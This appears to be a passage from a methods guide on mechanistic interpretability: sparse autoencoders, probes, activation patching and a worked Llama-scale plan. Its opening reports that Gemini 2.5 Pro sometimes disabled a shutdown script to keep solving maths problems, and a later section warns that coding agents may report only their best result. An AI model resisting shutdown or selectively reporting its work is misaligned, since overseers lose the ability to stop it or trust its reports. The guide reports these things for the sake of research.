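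Sometimes a researcher doesn't need to look inside the model. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took precedence, the model always complied.

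Models often leave out what influenced them, so reading the reasoning would not have been enough. In Eftekharizadeh's experiments, models rarely mentioned the expert's hint that had changed their answers. Changing the prompt was an intervention too, and it needed no access to the model's activations.

Nanda also recommends a deadline for open-ended exploration. After two weeks, his team aims to look for a measurable task that would show whether it has found something true and useful. If there isn't one, the team tries another approach or another problem. A beginner can work on projects that last only a few days, because most of the techniques run quickly on small models and the first project is unlikely to be the best one.

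### When a sparse autoencoder helps

A sparse autoencoder is mostly worth trying when the researcher can't yet name what she is looking for. Nanda, whose team spent most of 2024 on autoencoders, found them good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but worse than linear probes and steering vectors at detecting or changing a concept the team could already name.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on detection in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which Nanda co-wrote, so it is not independent of his view. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising basketball players by name, and trained classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they tried several ordinary classifiers and kept the one that did best on validation data. When they added classifiers built on autoencoder features to the options, they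 selected one of these for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

The autoencoders didn't help when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. Plain logistic regression did better on average when some labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) explains this pattern by distinguishing tasks that start with a known concept from tasks that aim to find one. A researcher who wants to detect sycophancy already has the concept, so an autoencoder can only lose information, because it imperfectly reconstructs an activation that a probe could read directly. But if she wants to know which qualities of a headline predict how many people click on it, she has no concept to train a probe on. An autoencoder gives her thousands of candidates,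 and a language model can describe each one.

The evidence for using autoencoders for discovery is weaker than the evidence against using them for detection. Movva, a co-author of the paper by Peng and colleagues, helped develop one of the two methods that the paper presents as successes. Kantamneni and colleagues at first found autoencoders promising for spotting misleading correlations and bad labels, which are also discovery tasks, but then got similar results with simpler methods. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge newer work in which autoencoders compete well on known concepts, especially when cost matters.

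For a researcher with one GPU, a downloaded autoencoder is worth trying when a lens shows nothing useful and she can't name a concept to probe for. She then needs fresh data to test whatever she finds, because with 65,536 features, a test at the usual 5 percent level would pick out about 3,300 even if none were related to the behaviour. Once she can name a promising concept, a probe or steering vector built for it usually works better.

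### A default order

For an explanation, it makes sense to begin with the methods that need the least preparation:

| Step | Go on if | Stop if | Skip ahead if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and prompting | The behaviour is reliable and simple changes to the prompt don't explain it | The model can't do the task, or a changed prompt answers the question | Matched prompt pairs already exist, so she can patch whole layers now |
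| Lens | The expected word ranks high on the right prompts and low on similar ones | (A blank reading is not a reason to stop) | The task requires the model to reason with that word, so she can try swapping it |
| Probe with controls | It beats the controls on new examples | Detection was the aim, and it works on unfamiliar data | The lens has already found the property |
| Attribution screen | Some components stand out, and still do when she resamples the pairs | She only needed to know which layers matter | The model is small enough to patch every head |
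| Targeted patching | The effects are larger than those of random components | They aren't, even when she patches components in groups | She only wants to claim that one particular edit changes the output |
| New prompts | She wants to extend the claim to another model | The result clearly holds or clearly fails | – |

If a lens or probe finds nothing, the researcher should try another position, another method or an intervention before ending the project, because lenses and probes can both miss information that models use. The researcher can stop if the model can't do the task, because then there is no mechanism to look for.

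If a probe performs well but patching has only weak effects, the researcher can still report that the property is decodable at that layer and that her interventions gave no evidence that the model uses it. She should say which interventions she tried, because other components may have compensated for them.

If attribution scores are spread evenly over hundreds of heads, patching the top 50 will explain little of the effect. The researcher could then report only which layers and positions matter. Barez and colleagues recommend stating how much of the model an analysis covered. A researcher with a negative finding would then write, for example, that "no deception circuit was found" among the connections with the top 10 percent of attribution scores, rather than that none exists.

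### The case for intervening early

Some researchers have a good argument for reversing part of this order. If readings miss things that models use, and an intervention is necessary anyway, the readings may not be worth the time.

Coarse patching also takes little compute. Patching the whole residual stream at each of 32 layers and three positions, on 20 pairs of prompts, takes 1,920 forward passes, or about a minute on the 8-billion-parameter model. On GPT-2 small, patching all 144 heads on 100 pairs takes about as much compute as 220 passes of the larger model, so there is hardly any reason to screen the heads first.

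Most of the work in patching is writing the prompt pairs. The two prompts must differ in the right way and produce an output the researcher can score, while a lens can work on any prompt, even when she doesn't know what to look for. Patching a whole layer also shows where something matters but not what it is. If layer 15 turns out to matter, she will probably want a lens or probe to suggest what the layer contains.

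The order should depend on what the researcher already has. If she has matched pairs and a clear output measure, it is better to patch whole layers straight after the behavioural tests, then read the layers where patching had an effect. Without them, a lens is the quicker way to form a hypothesis specific enough to write pairs for.

### Prompts for exploring and prompts for confirming

At almost every step, the researcher chooses something, such as a layer, a position or a shortlist of heads. The choice will look better on the prompts used to make it than on new ones, so the researcher needs to test it on separate prompts.

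Kantamneni and colleagues designed their comparison to avoid this problem. They warn that picking the best of many autoencoders by test score could have misled them into thinking that autoencoders beat the baselines, so they used the test data only for the final score.

Luck can account for much of the best result in a small project. Suppose a researcher trains probes to identify which of 32 countries a prompt is about, one probe for each combination of 32 layers and three positions, and tests each of the 96 probes on 64 examples. A probe performing at chance would get two right on average. If the tests were independent, the best of 96 probes performing at chance would typically get about six right, or three times the chance rate.

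Holding back prompts takes no extra computation, but if the researcher changes the method after seeing the results on them, those prompts become exploratory too, and she needs new ones. Before running the test, it helps to write down the layer, the position, the edit and the result that would count as failure.

### A worked plan: from a mountain to a capital city

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B completes "The capital of the country where Mount Fuji stands is". The model might first compute the country, Japan, and then its capital, or it might link Mount Fuji directly to Tokyo because the two often appear in the same texts. The researcher has one GPU with 24 GB of memory and runs the model at 16 bits.

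She lists 48 countries whose names are single tokens, so that a lens can show them. For each country she picks five landmarks, none in the capital. She sets aside 16 of the countries, with their 80 landmarks, and two alternative wordings of the question. She explores with the other 32 countries and their 160 landmarks.

**Behaviour.** She asks the model for the country each landmark is in and for that country's capital and main language, naming only the landmark. She also asks for the capital and main language of each country by name. If the model can name the capital from the landmark but not the country, it may be using the direct route from landmark to capital. She keeps only the landmarks for which it answers every question correctly.

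**Lens and probe.** During these runs she saves every layer's activations at the last token of the landmark's name and the two tokens after it, which takes less than 400 MB. She applies the logit lens and a ready-made Jacobian lens, and checks whether "Japan" ranks higher on prompts about Japanese landmarks than on the rest. If neither lens shows a difference, she trains a probe on three landmarks from each country and tests it on the remaining two from each. As a control, she fits the same probe to the landmarks' word vectors, because a name like "Mount Fuji" may reveal the country before the model has computed anything.

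**Coarse patching.** She takes 20 pairs of landmarks in different countries, such as Mount Fuji and Machu Picchu, and replaces the residual stream at each layer and position in turn with its value from the other landmark's prompt. She looks for the depth at which the effect moves from the landmark's name to the last position. Some of the other results are inevitable, because replacing early activations at the name is much like changing the landmark, and replacing the final activation at the last position always transfers the answer.

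Patching from Machu Picchu transfers everything about Machu Picchu, so it can't distinguish the two routes. She therefore swaps the lens directions for Japan and Peru, as in the spider example, at five layers and on 100 pairs. If the model uses the country, its answer to the capital question should change from "Tokyo" to "Lima". The same swap should change its answer to the language question from "Japanese" to "Spanish", which would be unlikely if the direction carried only the name of a capital. She repeats both tests with random directions. She also removes the country direction without replacing it, and if the model still answers "Tokyo", it may have another route.

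The researcher needs to test individual attention heads only if she wants to name the components involved. She screens all 1,024 heads by attribution on 100 pairs and patches the top 50 in both directions. She also patches the remaining heads in groups by layer, in case the screen missed any. Finally, she patches the heads that pass these tests together and compares them with 20 random sets of the same size.

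**Confirmation.** She settles every choice, then runs the swap on the countries and wordings she held back. The lens already has a direction for each country's name, so she doesn't need to fit anything new.

The sentences in the table depend on each step succeeding, and the letters stand for results she would have to fill in:

| Step | Forward passes | What she could then write |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 544 | "The model names the right capital for N percent of the landmarks, and knows both facts separately." |
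| Lens | None extra | "The unspoken country is readable at layers A to B." |
| Probe, if needed | None extra | "The country is decodable at layer A, and more accurately than from the word vectors." |
| Coarse patching | 1,920 | "Replacing the activation at layer A and this position changes the capital that the model names." |
| Country swap | 3,000 | "Swapping the country directions changes the capital and the language to match, and random swaps do not." |
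| Attribution screen | 300 | "These 50 heads are candidates." |
| Patching heads | 17,400 | "Replacing these heads' outputs together changes the answer more than replacing random sets does." |
| Confirmation | 1,072 for the swap, 6,720 more for the heads | "With nothing refitted, the result holds for 16 new countries and two new wordings." |

The total is about 31,000 passes, or 6,500 without the heads. The prompts are only about 15 tokens long, so the GPU spends most of each pass reading the model's weights from memory. If it reads a trillion bytes a second, one pass takes 16 milliseconds, and the whole plan takes about eight minutes. Research code could easily be several times slower, but the plan would still take no more than an afternoon. Finding 240 suitable landmarks will probably take longer.

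The 80 landmarks in the confirmation are not fully independent, because those in the same country share a direction, a capital and a language. This reduces the test's statistical power. If every landmark were independent, a success rate near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If all the landmarks in each country succeeded or failed together, there would be only 16 independent cases, and the margin would be about 24 points. Adding countries would therefore improve the estimate more than adding landmarks in the same countries.

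To compare wordings, she can use a score that Barez and colleagues propose:

consistency = average over prompts of [1 − Var(s) / E(s²)],

where s is the effect of the intervention on one wording of a prompt. Effects of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three wordings give 0.99, and effects of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.70. The size of the effect needs reporting as well, because an effect of 0.01 on every wording would score a perfect 1.

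If everything worked, she would have good evidence that the country direction affects the answer in the expected way on questions of this type. She would still not know how the model gets from the landmark to the country, or whether it also uses the direct route, so she could not write that this is *the* mechanism.

### A small model studied thoroughly or a large one studied lightly?

With the same GPU time, a researcher can examine every attention head of a small model or test a few hypotheses on a large one. The choice depends partly on whether findings transfer from small models to large ones, and there is little direct evidence about whether they do.

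In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) tested a simple case on a 2022 Mac laptop. He studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For each size, he examined nine versions trained from different random seeds, each at 16 points during training.

The heads developed at similar times in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all of them accounted for 95 percent of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. In larger models the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and ended up stronger.

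Their location was much less consistent. Even among copies of the smallest model that differed only in random seed, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others. A general finding, like that models of this family develop previous-token heads early in training, therefore transferred well, but the specific layer did not transfer even to another copy of the same model.

This is about the easiest possible test of transfer. The models shared an architecture and training data, the largest had only 410 million parameters, and attending to the previous token is useful to almost any language model. Trott measured where the heads attended, but not whether the models' predictions depended on those heads. We can't tell from his results whether a route from landmarks to capitals would be the same in a model 20 times larger.

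Orgad and colleagues describe small models and tasks with single-token answers as useful testbeds, but warn that the lessons may not carry over to realistic use. They want researchers to apply methods to large models and natural data.

The best compromise is usually to explore on the smallest model that reliably shows the behaviour, then repeat the main test on a larger one. GPT-2 small is fine for learning to patch, but it may not have learned enough landmarks for this question. A 1-billion-parameter model might be enough for debugging the code and choosing the controls. The researcher would have to choose the layers and heads again on the 8-billion-parameter model, since those choices are the least likely to transfer.

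She could then repeat the swap on a model of similar size from another family, which would take a few more minutes of GPU time. This would support a claim about language models in general better than patching another thousand heads in the first model would. A 70-billion-parameter model needs rented hardware, but the swap and its confirmation take only a few thousand short passes, so even a small study could include the most important test.

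### What coding agents change

AI agents can take over much of the work that makes these projects slow. Barez and colleagues describe agents that choose and run interpretability tools themselves. In their example, an agent investigating hidden gender bias fits a probe for gender, turns it into a steering vector and tests whether the model uses it. It also finds suitable layers and positions.

If an agent can draft the prompt pairs and the code in an hour instead of days, a 55-minute patching sweep takes up about half of the total time, so a 10-second attribution screen becomes more attractive. The researcher may also use the time saved to study more models, run more controls and test more rival hypotheses, and compute could then become the limit again.

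The reasons for starting with simple methods still apply when an agent does the interpretability work. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations, have not clearly helped interpretability agents so far. An agent that only varies prompts and watches the outputs can be useful if its explanations predict what the model will do next.

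Transfer between models still matters even if a lab can automatically rerun its tools on each new model. Trott argues that researchers would still need a way to describe how the mechanisms those tools find are alike or different.

The main new risk is that an agent can try 50 combinations of layers, measures and replacement values in a few hours and report only the best one. The researcher should therefore keep the held-back prompts where the agent can't read them, and ask for a log of everything it tried. She should also read a random sample of the prompts it wrote, since a mistake in the pairs can produce a convincing but false result.

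Two quick tests catch many errors in patching code. Replacing an activation with its own value from the same run should change nothing. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, replacing the whole residual stream at every position with the other prompt's values should reproduce that prompt's output, up to rounding. Each test takes a few forward passes, and she can run both before trusting any result from code she didn't write.
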